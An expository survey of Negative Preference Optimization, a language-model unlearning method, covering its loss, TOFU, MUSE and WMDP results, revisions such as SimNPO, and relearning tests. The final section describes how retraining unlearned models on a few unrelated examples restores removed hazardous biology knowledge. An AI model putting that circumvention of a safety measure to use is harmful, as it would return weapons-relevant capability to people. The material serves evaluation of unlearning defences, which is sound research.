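# Negative Preference Optimization (NPO): its reception in language-model unlearning and hazardous-knowledge removal

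## How NPO works and what its authors showed in 2024

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is a training objective for machine unlearning, which means changing a trained language model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Ruiqi Zhang, Licong Lin, Yu Bai and Song Mei published it in April 2024. Someone might invoke a privacy law to have personal details erased from a model, or a developer might want to remove knowledge that would help a user build a weapon. Retraining from scratch without the data would work, but for a large model that costs far too much to repeat for every request.

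In unlearning research, the forget set is the data that the model should lose, and the retain set is the data on which it should keep performing well. A model trained from the start without the forget set is called the retrained model, and it is the ideal that unlearning tries to match. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this aim influence removal and distinguishes it from full removal, where the developer wants as little of the targeted knowledge left as possible. A retrained model may still work out a dangerous answer from related material in the retain set, which counts as success for influence removal but not for full removal. Zhang and colleagues adopted influence removal as their standard.

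### Gradient ascent and catastrophic collapse

Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction loss, −log π_θ(y|x), where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to answer y after question x. Gradient ascent (GA), the simplest unlearning method, runs this in reverse on the forget set. Written as a quantity to minimise, its loss is

L_GA = E[log π_θ(y|x)]

where E is the average over the forget set.

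The logarithm has no lower bound, so cutting an answer's probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 lowers this loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 10^-20 to 10^-21, when the model already had practically no chance of producing the answer. GA therefore keeps pushing on examples that the model has already forgotten. This is clearest in a logistic model, where the gradient for each example is proportional to 1 − π_θ. Ordinary training raises π_θ towards 1, so the gradient shrinks as the model learns, whereas GA lowers π_θ towards 0, so the gradient grows towards its maximum and stays there. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that the GA gradient contains a factor of 1/p for each token (a word or piece of a word), where p is the token's remaining probability, so the least likely tokens get the most weight.

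Since a network stores everything in the same parameters, this endless push damages unrelated abilities too. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that models started producing gibberish after only two epochs (passes through the forget set), even with methods that also used retain data. One model, asked about an invented novelist's career, ended up repeating "running running running". Wang and colleagues measured the damage by comparing the direction of each GA update with the direction that would harm performance on other data. On Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, the harm to other data mirrored the effect on the forget set in both size and timing.

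Zhang and colleagues tried stopping GA early, before the collapse, but found no reliable stopping point. On their smallest task, GA did best at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated fast. The best step was different on other tasks.

### From preference pairs to the NPO loss

NPO takes its form from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a way of training models on human preferences. For each question DPO takes a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l and raises the first relative to the second, scoring each by how far its probability has moved from that of a frozen reference model. The loss is

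L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), π_ref is the reference model and β is a positive constant.

In unlearning there is an obvious rejected answer, the one in the forget set, and no obvious preferred one. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the y_w term and took the model as it was before unlearning as the reference. What remains is −log σ(−β log(π_θ/π_ref)). Because −log σ(−z) equals log(1 + e^z), multiplying by 2/β gives

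L_NPO = (2/β)·E[log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β)]

This loss cannot fall below zero, whereas the GA loss can fall for ever. The practical difference shows in the gradient:

∇L_NPO = E[W · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)], with W = 2π_θ^β/(π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

For each example, the NPO gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by the weight W. This weight derives from a similar factor in DPO's gradient. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without that factor could make a model degenerate.

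Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.1, according to *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that three of NPO's four authors co-wrote.

| Answer's probability relative to the reference model | That ratio to the power 0.1 | NPO weight W | GA weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^-10 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 10^-20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |

These ratios are less extreme than they look, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a 50-token answer, a ratio of 10^-10 means each token has dropped to about 63% of its former probability, and 10^-20 means about 40%. NPO therefore begins to ease off while individual tokens are still fairly likely.

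A smaller β delays the easing, and NPO becomes GA as β goes to 0. For any fixed ratio r = π_θ/π_ref, r^β tends to 1 in this limit, so W tends to 1 for every example. Subtracting the constant (2/β)·log 2 from the loss leaves (2/β)·log((1 + r^β)/2). For small β, r^β is close to 1 + β log r, so the logarithm is close to (β/2)·log r and the whole expression is close to log r. This is the GA loss for the example, shifted by a term that does not depend on θ.

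Later measurements support the view that the weight accounts for most of NPO's effect, but they also show its limits. Wang and colleagues found that the average W falls quickly from 1 towards 0 during training. They also found that W tends to favour examples whose removal does little harm to other data, which protects the model, but those examples contribute less to the forgetting. Fan and colleagues note that the model starts as an exact copy of the reference, so W is 1 for every example and NPO's first steps are GA steps. They link this to a sharp loss of general ability in the early epochs, and give it as one of their reasons for proposing a revised method, SimNPO.

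### The divergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues also proved that NPO drifts more slowly than GA in binary logistic regression, which gives each input one of two labels and is far simpler than a language model. They assume that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions (n ≤ d) and that the inputs are nearly orthogonal, with every pairwise inner product below a constant divided by n. They also assume that the inputs and starting parameters have bounded length and that the step size η for NPO is at most 1.

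Under GA, the distance from the starting model after t steps then lies between two constant multiples of ηt/√n, so it grows linearly. Under NPO, it grows like √n·log(1 + cηt/n) for some constant c. Taking ten times as many steps therefore moves the model about ten times as far under GA, but adds only a fixed amount to the distance late in an NPO run.

The distance in the theorem is the size of the change in the model's scores on the forget examples, so slow drift and slow forgetting are the same quantity. The theorem does not include a retain set, so the claim that a slowly drifting model keeps its other abilities rests on experiments. The theorem also gives no bound on how much information about the forget set remains in the parameters. If anything, a model that stays near its starting point may retain more of that information.

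The first of those experiments used a small classifier with 200 synthetic examples to forget and 1,000 to retain. Zhang and colleagues compared each method's predictions with those of a retrained model. On the forget set, almost every method came very close to the retrained model within 1,200 steps. On the retain set, GA then diverged, with or without an added retain loss (the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set). NPO with a retain loss worsened slowly and levelled off.

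### TOFU and its two scores

To test NPO on language models, they used TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues had released in January 2024. It contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, all written by GPT-4. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning on TOFU, and researchers can produce a true retrained model with little compute by fine-tuning on the remaining authors alone. The standard tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

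TOFU's measure of forgetting starts with a truth ratio for each question in the forget set. This is the average probability that the model gives to five wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrased right answer, both adjusted for length. The ratio is low for a model that retains information about the author in question. Forget quality compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which converts the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions into a p-value. A high p-value means that the test finds no significant difference between the two models' ratios. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

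The second score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: answer probability, word overlap with the correct answer and truth ratio, each measured on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on general facts. Because the mean is harmonic, it drops to near zero if any one of the nine does. Maini and colleagues explain that forget quality is not enough on its own, because a model that outputs gibberish can give right and wrong answers equally tiny probabilities and so get a high forget quality.

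A p-value is an awkward measure for this purpose. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation 2·exp(−N·D²), where N is the number of forget questions and D is the largest gap between the distributions. With D = 0.2, the 40 questions of the 1% task yield a p-value of about 0.40, which passes, while the 200 questions of the 5% task yield about 0.0007, which fails. Scores on forget sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark that adds images to a set of fictitious authors, replaced the p-value with a direct distance between distributions after finding that the p-value did not change monotonically as models moved closer to the retrained one.

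Forget quality also depends on which answers are scored. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied GA to the 1% task. The base-10 logarithm of forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, although the model still recited forgotten answers word for word. When they scored the same model on the original answers instead of paraphrases, the result was −31.05. Even −5.03 is well below the 0.05 threshold (about −1.3 on the log scale), so the run was not a success, but it shows that an improvement in the score can be misleading.

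### Results from 1% to 90%

Zhang and colleagues ran their TOFU experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat, with ten epochs of unlearning and five random seeds. When the task was to forget 1% of the data, three NPO variants reached near-perfect forget quality, and some older methods also passed the 0.05 threshold. At 5%, only NPO-based methods passed. At 10%, every baseline failed, and only NPO with a retain loss combined meaningful forgetting with good utility. Zhang and colleagues published these results mainly as plots, but Fan and colleagues, following the same NPO setup, give numerical results for the 5% and 10% tasks.

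| Model | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| GA | about 10^-9 | 0.00 | about 10^-16 | 0.00 |
| GA with retain loss | about 10^-9 | 0.56 | about 10^-15 | 0.54 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The gap in forget quality is very large, and GA's utility of zero shows catastrophic collapse. But NPO's utility of 0.57 understates the damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep. In the same runs at 5%, the overlap between the NPO model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.47 on the retain set, which covers the other fictitious authors. The average hides this loss because scores on real authors and general facts barely moved.

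The forget-quality result also depends on the training setup. Wang and colleagues ran NPO on Llama-2-7B for five epochs with β = 0.5 and a different term to protect the retain set, and got log p-values of about −10 at 5% and −12 at 10%, far below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues plotted each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which a developer without a retrained model could not identify. That choice helps GA at least as much as NPO, since NPO's forget quality plateaued.

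Zhang and colleagues also tested forgetting much larger shares of TOFU than the benchmark's standard tasks require. At 20% and 30%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method with forget quality above 0.05. At 50%, the default version reached only about 0.001. Raising the weight on the retain loss to 5 brought it above 0.05 with utility above 0.55, and a weight of 12 did the same at 90%. These were the first reasonable results for forgetting half or more of TOFU. However, forget quality was measured by proxy for every task above 10%, using questions from the standard 10% forget set.

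On the 10% task, forget quality rose as the retain weight increased from 0 to 2, then fell as it increased to 5. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence structure and answer templates while the NPO term removes the particular facts. Forget quality measures how closely a model resembles a retrained one, which answers questions about unfamiliar authors fluently and in the right form but with the wrong details. If the retain loss is weighted too heavily, it overwhelms the NPO term. The sample outputs, which have wrong names in well-formed sentences, are consistent with this explanation, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the mechanism separately.

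All of this language-model evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one dataset, which the model had just learned through brief fine-tuning. Knowledge from pre-training is scattered over many documents and could be harder to isolate. Maini and colleagues list the absence of such knowledge among TOFU's limitations. Zhang and colleagues cite WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but did not test on it. They left adversarial prompts, which are designed to recover forgotten answers, to future work.

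## How NPO became a standard baseline and was revised, 2024 to 2026

Within about a year of NPO's publication, researchers were running it on two benchmarks harder than TOFU. MUSE uses real books and news articles, and WMDP covers hazardous knowledge. NPO damaged a model's other abilities much more on these benchmarks than on TOFU, and most later revisions try to reduce that damage.

### MUSE: real texts and six criteria

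*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists six properties that an unlearned model should have. Three protect the owner of the data. The model should not reproduce the forgotten text word for word, answer questions about it, or show signs of having been trained on it. The other three matter to whoever runs the model. It should keep its other abilities, even when the forget set is large or when removal requests arrive one after another.

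One of the two test sets is a collection of BBC news articles published after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget, compared with about 0.15 million in TOFU. The other is the Harry Potter series, with a fan wiki about the books as the retain set. As with TOFU, the researchers first fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on the data so they could produce a retrained model for comparison.

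They scored memorisation and utility by word overlap with the correct text, on a scale from 0 to 100. For privacy they used a membership inference attack, in which an attacker uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether the model trained on it. The attack's AUC (area under the curve) is 0.5 when the attacker does no better than chance, and 0 or 1 when the attacker can perfectly separate text the model trained on from text it didn't. The privacy leakage score is the percentage difference between the unlearned model's AUC and the retrained model's. A strongly negative score means that the forgotten text still has the low loss typical of training data, while a strongly positive one means that its loss is unusually high.

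Lee and colleagues tested NPO alone, NPO with a retain loss, and NPO with a KL term, which keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

| Model | Verbatim recall, News | Answers about forgotten articles, News | Privacy leakage, News | Utility, News | Utility, Books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 74.5 |
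| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 | 22.8 |
| NPO with KL term | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 | 44.6 |

Used alone, NPO collapsed as completely as GA did. Its bounded loss slows the drift from the original model but does not stop it, and on forget sets of this size the slower drift was still enough to cause collapse.

NPO with a retain loss almost eliminated verbatim recall of the news articles, but the model still answered questions about them nearly as well as before. It also failed on privacy. Its leakage score of 105.8 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97, given the retrained model's AUC of 0.47, so an attacker could nearly always pick out the forgotten articles. The KL version failed in the opposite direction, with a score barely different from the original model's. Of the eight methods in the study, GA came closest to the privacy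 target on the news articles, at 5.2, but its model was useless for anything else.

Utility also fell as the news forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and tended to fall with each of four successive removal requests.

### WMDP: a field of knowledge instead of a list of records

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a different kind of unlearning target, hazardous knowledge. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) uses multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for this knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The benchmark also supplies papers and documents from these fields as a forget set. A method does well if it lowers WMDP accuracy to about 25% without lowering the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

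In TOFU and MUSE, the forget set lists exactly what the model should lose, so success means matching a model retrained without that data. Nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology, so WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, and its forget set is only a sample of the relevant text. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) call this open-ended unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) reserve the word "unlearning" for it and call the removal of listed data "untraining".

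The distinction matters because NPO's loss lowers the probability of particular passages. On WMDP, the model has to fail at questions whose answers may appear nowhere in those passages, while still answering harmless biology questions that use the same vocabulary. The MUSE news result suggests this may be difficult, since it showed that a model can lose a text's wording without losing its content.

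Li and colleagues published their own method with the benchmark, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. Its forget loss is

L_RMU = E[‖M_θ(x) − c·u‖²]

where M_θ(x) is the activation at a chosen middle layer when the model reads hazardous text x, u is a random vector, and c is a constant that sets its size. Training pushes the activations for hazardous text towards c·u, which has nothing to do with the text's meaning, so the later layers receive noise. A retain term protects the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

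Fan and colleagues compared NPO and RMU on Zephyr-7B in their SimNPO paper. No open-source version of NPO for WMDP existed, so they adapted the TOFU code. NPO lowered biology accuracy from 65% to 26%, almost to chance, and RMU lowered it to 32%. But NPO also lowered the MMLU score from 59% to 44%, while RMU lowered it only to 57%. They attribute the difference to RMU updating only layers 5, 6 and 7, whereas NPO updates the whole model. They did not test this explanation by restricting NPO to those layers.

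*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions to compare a new method with RMU.

### SimNPO and the trouble with a reference model

SimNPO is the best-known revision of NPO. Three of NPO's authors, Licong Lin, Ruiqi Zhang and Song Mei, wrote the paper with Chongyu Fan and others at Michigan State University. In the paper, published at NeurIPS in 2025, they trace two of NPO's faults to its reference model.

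One fault of NPO is that it weights the answers in the forget set badly. An answer's weight W depends on how far its probability has fallen from its starting value, not on how low that probability is now. Suppose that two answers both have a probability of 10^-10. One started near 1, so its weight at β = 0.1 has dropped to 0.18. The other started at 10^-10 because the model never learned it, so its weight is still 1. NPO then gives more than five times as much weight to the answer that needs no forgetting.

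To test this, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the retain set and only half of TOFU's 5% forget set, then ran NPO on both halves. Forget quality was 0.47 on the half the model had never seen and 0.00 on the half it had memorised. SimNPO scored 0.70 on both.

Answer length causes a similar imbalance. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the same small change per token moves a long answer's log-probability much further than a short one's. On the ordinary 5% task, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers and 0.58 for the shorter half. The researchers reproduced both imbalances with a small GPT-2 model trained on artificial sequences, where they could set length and memorisation directly.

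The other fault is NPO's early phase as near-GA, while every W is still close to 1.

Simply deleting the reference model from the weight would turn NPO back into GA. Fan and colleagues instead borrowed from SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and has no reference model. This gives the SimNPO loss:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β)·E[log σ(−(β/|y|)·log π_θ(y|x) − γ)]

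where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and γ is a margin that makes the forgetting stricter. Larger values of γ cost utility, so they set it to 0 by default. If p stands for π_θ(y|x)^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, the loss with γ = 0 becomes

L_SimNPO = (2/β)·E[log(1 + p^β)]

This is the NPO loss with p in place of the ratio π_θ/π_ref. The weight on each example's GA gradient changes in the same way, with an extra division by length:

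W′ = (1/|y|)·2p^β/(1 + p^β)

Because p is much less extreme than the probability of a whole answer, β has to be larger, and Fan and colleagues searched between 1.5 and 3.5 on the 5% task. At β = 2.5, and before the division by length, an answer whose tokens average 90% probability gets a weight of 0.87, and one whose tokens average 40% gets 0.18. SimNPO applies these different weights from the first step, whereas NPO would start both answers at a weight of 1. Part of the gain comes from the division by length alone. As β goes to 0, SimNPO becomes GA with each example divided by its length, and this version had clearly better forget quality than ordinary GA when both used a retain loss.

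The results from Fan and colleagues, all with a retain loss, are as follows.

| Measure | NPO | SimNPO | Retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOFU 5%, forget quality | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| TOFU 5%, utility | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| TOFU 10%, forget quality | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| TOFU 10%, utility | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| MUSE News, answers about forgotten articles | 56.9 | 44.8 | 33.3 |
| MUSE News, privacy leakage | 108.9 | 72.9 | 0.0 |
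| MUSE News, utility | 37.6 | 39.7 | 53.8 |
| MUSE Books, utility | 23.7 | 48.3 | 74.5 |
| WMDP, biology accuracy | 26% | 26% | none exists |
| WMDP, MMLU score | 44% | 48% | none exists |

SimNPO is at least as good as NPO on every row, and it doubles NPO's utility on the Harry Potter books. But it closes only a small part of the gap in utility on the news articles and WMDP. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that both methods work by driving the model away from its original state, which inevitably reduces utility, and that the loss is most evident on WMDP.

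### Replacement answers and selective forgetting

NPO keeps only DPO's term for rejected answers, so its loss doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. Fan and colleagues found that some NPO models repeated themselves or inserted German words such as "Hinweis" into English answers. In January 2025, Anmol Mekala, Vineeth Dorna and colleagues published Alternate Preference Optimization (AltPO), which restores the term for preferred answers. It pairs each answer to be forgotten with plausible alternatives, so a model that should forget an author's birthplace learns to name another city.

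NPO may already push a model towards particular substitute answers, even though its loss doesn't specify any. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) ran NPO on TOFU's 5% task with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and recorded each finished model's answers to a set of held-out questions. For checkpoints saved every ten steps during training, they then calculated whether an NPO update would make those final answers more likely. They did this by taking the inner product of the gradient of the NPO loss and the gradient of the prediction loss on the final answers, where a positive value means that the update would make them more likely.

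The value was positive at every checkpoint. Some of this is close to guaranteed, because NPO's updates produced the final model and so must, on balance, have led towards its answers. The consistency is more informative, because it shows that the model did not move between substitute answers before settling. When Wang and colleagues applied the same test to the part of DPO that lowers the probability of rejected answers, they found no such steady pull on questions like those in training. The test measures the rise of the new answers, not whether the old ones are still in the parameters.

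Another group of revisions narrows what the model has to forget. In a sentence about where an author was born, only the name of the city is private, but NPO lowers the probability of the whole sentence. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, blame this for much of the lost utility. In their runs on TOFU's 5% forget set, model utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11 over ten epochs of NPO.

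Their method first sorts the words of each forget example into unwanted and general. Either ChatGPT labels the unwanted words, or a small model, DistilBERT, tries to guess each word with that word masked. Words that DistilBERT guesses correctly count as general, and the rest as unwanted. Applying NPO only to the unwanted words still reduced utility by 74%. The general words also became less likely, although the loss no longer targeted them.

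Zhou and colleagues therefore also added an ordinary training loss on the general words and replaced NPO's probabilities with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A model can make a word less probable by raising the scores of all the other words, which disturbs its predictions generally. Training it to lower the word's own logit avoids rewarding this. The resulting method, Targeted Preference Optimization (TPO), kept about 70% of utility on the 10% task and had the best forget quality of the methods they compared.

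The MUSE results are less convincing. On the news articles, with a retain loss, TPO brought privacy leakage to −6.1, compared with 109.6 for NPO. But on questions about the articles it was meant to forget, TPO's model scored 54.7, compared with 45.0 for NPO's and 31.7 for a retrained model. It also reproduced much more of the text verbatim. TPO looks better on privacy partly because it forgot less. The researchers did not test it on WMDP, and they describe removing hazardous knowledge as a separate line of work. It is unclear which words in a virology paper TPO should mark as unwanted, since the danger may lie in how ordinary technical terms combine.

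### Where NPO ranks

NPO became a baseline largely for practical reasons. Its loss takes a few lines of code, it needs only the forget set and a frozen copy of the model, and it is much more stable than GA. Other researchers have also used it as the base for variants that resist relearning. Since March 2025 it has been available in OpenUnlearning, a library in which Dorna and colleagues collected nine unlearning methods and the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks. Before that, the TOFU and MUSE versions of NPO used different formulations, so "NPO" did not always mean the same method from one paper to the next. None of this is evidence that NPO removes knowledge. When a new method beats NPO, it does so on a particular set of scores, and NPO's rank changes a good deal with the choice of scores.

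Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning runs each. They combined each method's scores for forgetting, privacy and utility into a harmonic mean.

| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
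| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| GA with retain loss | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

NPO ranks low entirely because of its privacy score. If privacy were excluded, its harmonic mean would be 0.68, ahead of both RMU and SimNPO. The tuning procedure probably contributed to the low privacy score. Computing privacy scores requires a retrained model, which a real developer would not have, so Dorna and colleagues chose settings by forgetting and utility alone. This favours settings that forget more than a retrained model would, and a membership inference attack can detect the excess. They warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings. AltPO does no better than NPO overall, even though two of its authors also led the comparison.

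On WMDP, NPO is weak at preserving the model's utility. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve methods on the benchmark's biology questions, using Llama-3 8B Instruct, and sorts them into three families. Divergence-driven methods, including GA with a retain loss, NPO and SimNPO, push the model's outputs away from the original model's. Representation-misalignment methods, including RMU, scramble internal activations. Rejection-based methods train the model to decline, for instance by answering "I don't know".

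Measured by multiple choice, NPO and RMU removed knowledge about equally well, with accuracies of 28% and 27%, but their written answers were very different. Given a question about the risks of synthesising viruses, the NPO model repeated the string "@nate", while the RMU model produced an irrelevant but recognisable English phrase. The NPO model gave the letters A, B, C and D nearly identical scores close to zero, and its most likely next tokens were meaningless. Its near-chance accuracy therefore reflects broken output and does not show whether the model still holds the answer.

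NPO also hurt performance on harmless tasks. It scored 46% on MMLU, against 60% for RMU, and did much worse at following instructions and writing out solutions to arithmetic problems. When Fan and colleagues averaged multiple-choice and written results, representation misalignment methods ranked first, rejection methods second, and divergence-driven methods last. SimNPO was the best of the divergence-driven methods.

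TRIAGE, from September 2026, classifies unlearning methods by where their changes fall instead of ranking them. Ataee and Triantafillou used squared gradients to measure how sensitive a model's loss is to each parameter before and after unlearning. They measured this on the forget set, on neighbouring material that the model should keep, and on general text. A well-targeted method should change sensitivity on the forget set much more than on the other two.

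On WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B, NPO changed sensitivity by 6.1% on the forget set, 12.2% on neighbouring material and 1.9% on general text. Ataee and Triantafillou call this pattern "collateral dominant", and SimNPO shows it too. RMU's figures were 7.1%, 6.0% and 0.2%. It was the only one of twelve methods to change the forget set more than neighbouring material, though the difference is within the margin of error. NPO also raised perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 10^30 on neighbouring text but barely changed it on general text, so an evaluation that checked only general text would have missed the effect.

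The effects on exam results were milder. NPO cut accuracy by 29% on the hazardous questions and by 16% on related MMLU subjects such as virology and computer security, so by this measure it affected its target more. Across the twelve methods, the internal and behavioural measures were essentially uncorrelated, and Ataee and Triantafillou do not claim that one predicts the other. NPO's selectivity also depends on the task. On the Harry Potter books, with the same model, it changed sensitivity by 13.3% on the forget set and only 0.03% on neighbouring text. NPO seems to be much better at forgetting material with clear boundaries, and a series of novels has clearer boundaries than biology does.

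## Whether further training brings the knowledge back, 2024 to 2026

When an unlearned model answers hazardous questions no better than chance, the knowledge may be impossible to recover from its parameters (removal), or it may still be there but not show in the answers (suppression). Researchers can't tell which from ordinary test scores, so they often use relearning, which means training the unlearned model further to see whether the ability returns.

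How quickly a model relearns a subject can indicate whether unlearning removed the knowledge. A model that never learned virology needs a great deal of text to learn it, so if a few dozen examples restore accuracy on hundreds of questions, the knowledge was probably still in the model. The test also reflects a real risk, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further.

The main objection is that the model could have learned the answers from the new training examples. If the examples contain the answers, a higher score afterwards is weak evidence that the model had kept them.

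### Training on harmless text

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by training on material with little connection to the test questions. Their paper, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, was an early, general critique of unlearning as a safety measure. They examined whether unlearning differs in kind from ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse. On Zephyr-7B, they tested the public RMU model, their own NPO model (trained with a retain loss), and a model they trained with DPO to refuse hazardous questions. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

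| WMDP biology accuracy | NPO | RMU | Refusal training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | 29.5% | 29.9% | 27.9% |
| After 5 forget-set examples | 47.4% | 62.4% | 57.3% |
| After 10 retain-set examples | 52.7% | 61.6% | 57.0% |

Retraining on ten retain-set examples restored about 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed and about 66% of the accuracy that NPO had removed. The retain set covers general biology, so ten examples from it cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions about pathogens. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully. NPO was therefore the most resistant of the three to light retraining, but it still mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. Some of its resistance may come from wider damage to the model, since its MMLU score was 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU and 58.1% for the original model.

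### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed their test around the teaching objection. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final parameters should not depend on which answer is true. In symbols,

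I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the model's parameters before unlearning, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and test it on the other fifth (157 questions). Retraining may undo a general tendency not to output such facts, but it cannot teach the model the facts in the test.

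They ran this mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three sets of facts from pre-training: dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions filtered to remove overlaps. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone scores about 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, an unlearned model at 88% of its accuracy would score about 53%, which is four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original model's score.

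Deeb and Roger tested GA with a retain loss, RMU, and training on random wrong answers, but not NPO, so their 88% figure does not cover it. NPO's gradient is a weighted version of GA's, so there is no obvious reason for NPO to remove more knowledge than GA does, though this is an inference.

Weakening the retain requirement did not prevent recovery either. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on the retained material to 25%.

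The results were different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it randomly generated birthdays and then unlearned them. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rate for the other two methods was below 35%. Their accuracy was therefore also below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so little or none of the knowledge had come back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, although they tried only one such dataset. If they are right, relearning tests on TOFU and MUSE, which both add their knowledge by fine-tuning, may make NPO look more durable than it would be on knowledge from pre-training.

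To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, they also built a model that was certain to contain it. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the network's layers, froze those layers, and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

A failure to recover facts would be less conclusive, because each fact could still be hidden in a different place in the model, and uncovering some would not uncover the rest. The test also needs separate facts, so it can't be used for a skill such as programming.

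### How much relearning teaches

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the teaching objection holds even when the training examples and test questions seem unrelated. The team, which included three of TOFU's creators, turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of them. The model had no knowledge of TOFU's fictitious authors to recover, but its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, so it must have picked up regularities in how the questions and answers were written. In an unlearned model, the same gain would look like returning knowledge.

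The format of the training data also affects how easily the knowledge returns. Feng and colleagues used NPO to unlearn WMDP biology from multiple-choice questions and RMU to unlearn it from scientific papers, then retrained each model on retain data in both formats. Relearning generally took fewer examples when the format matched that of the unlearning data. An evaluator who retrains on a different format could therefore underestimate how much knowledge remains.

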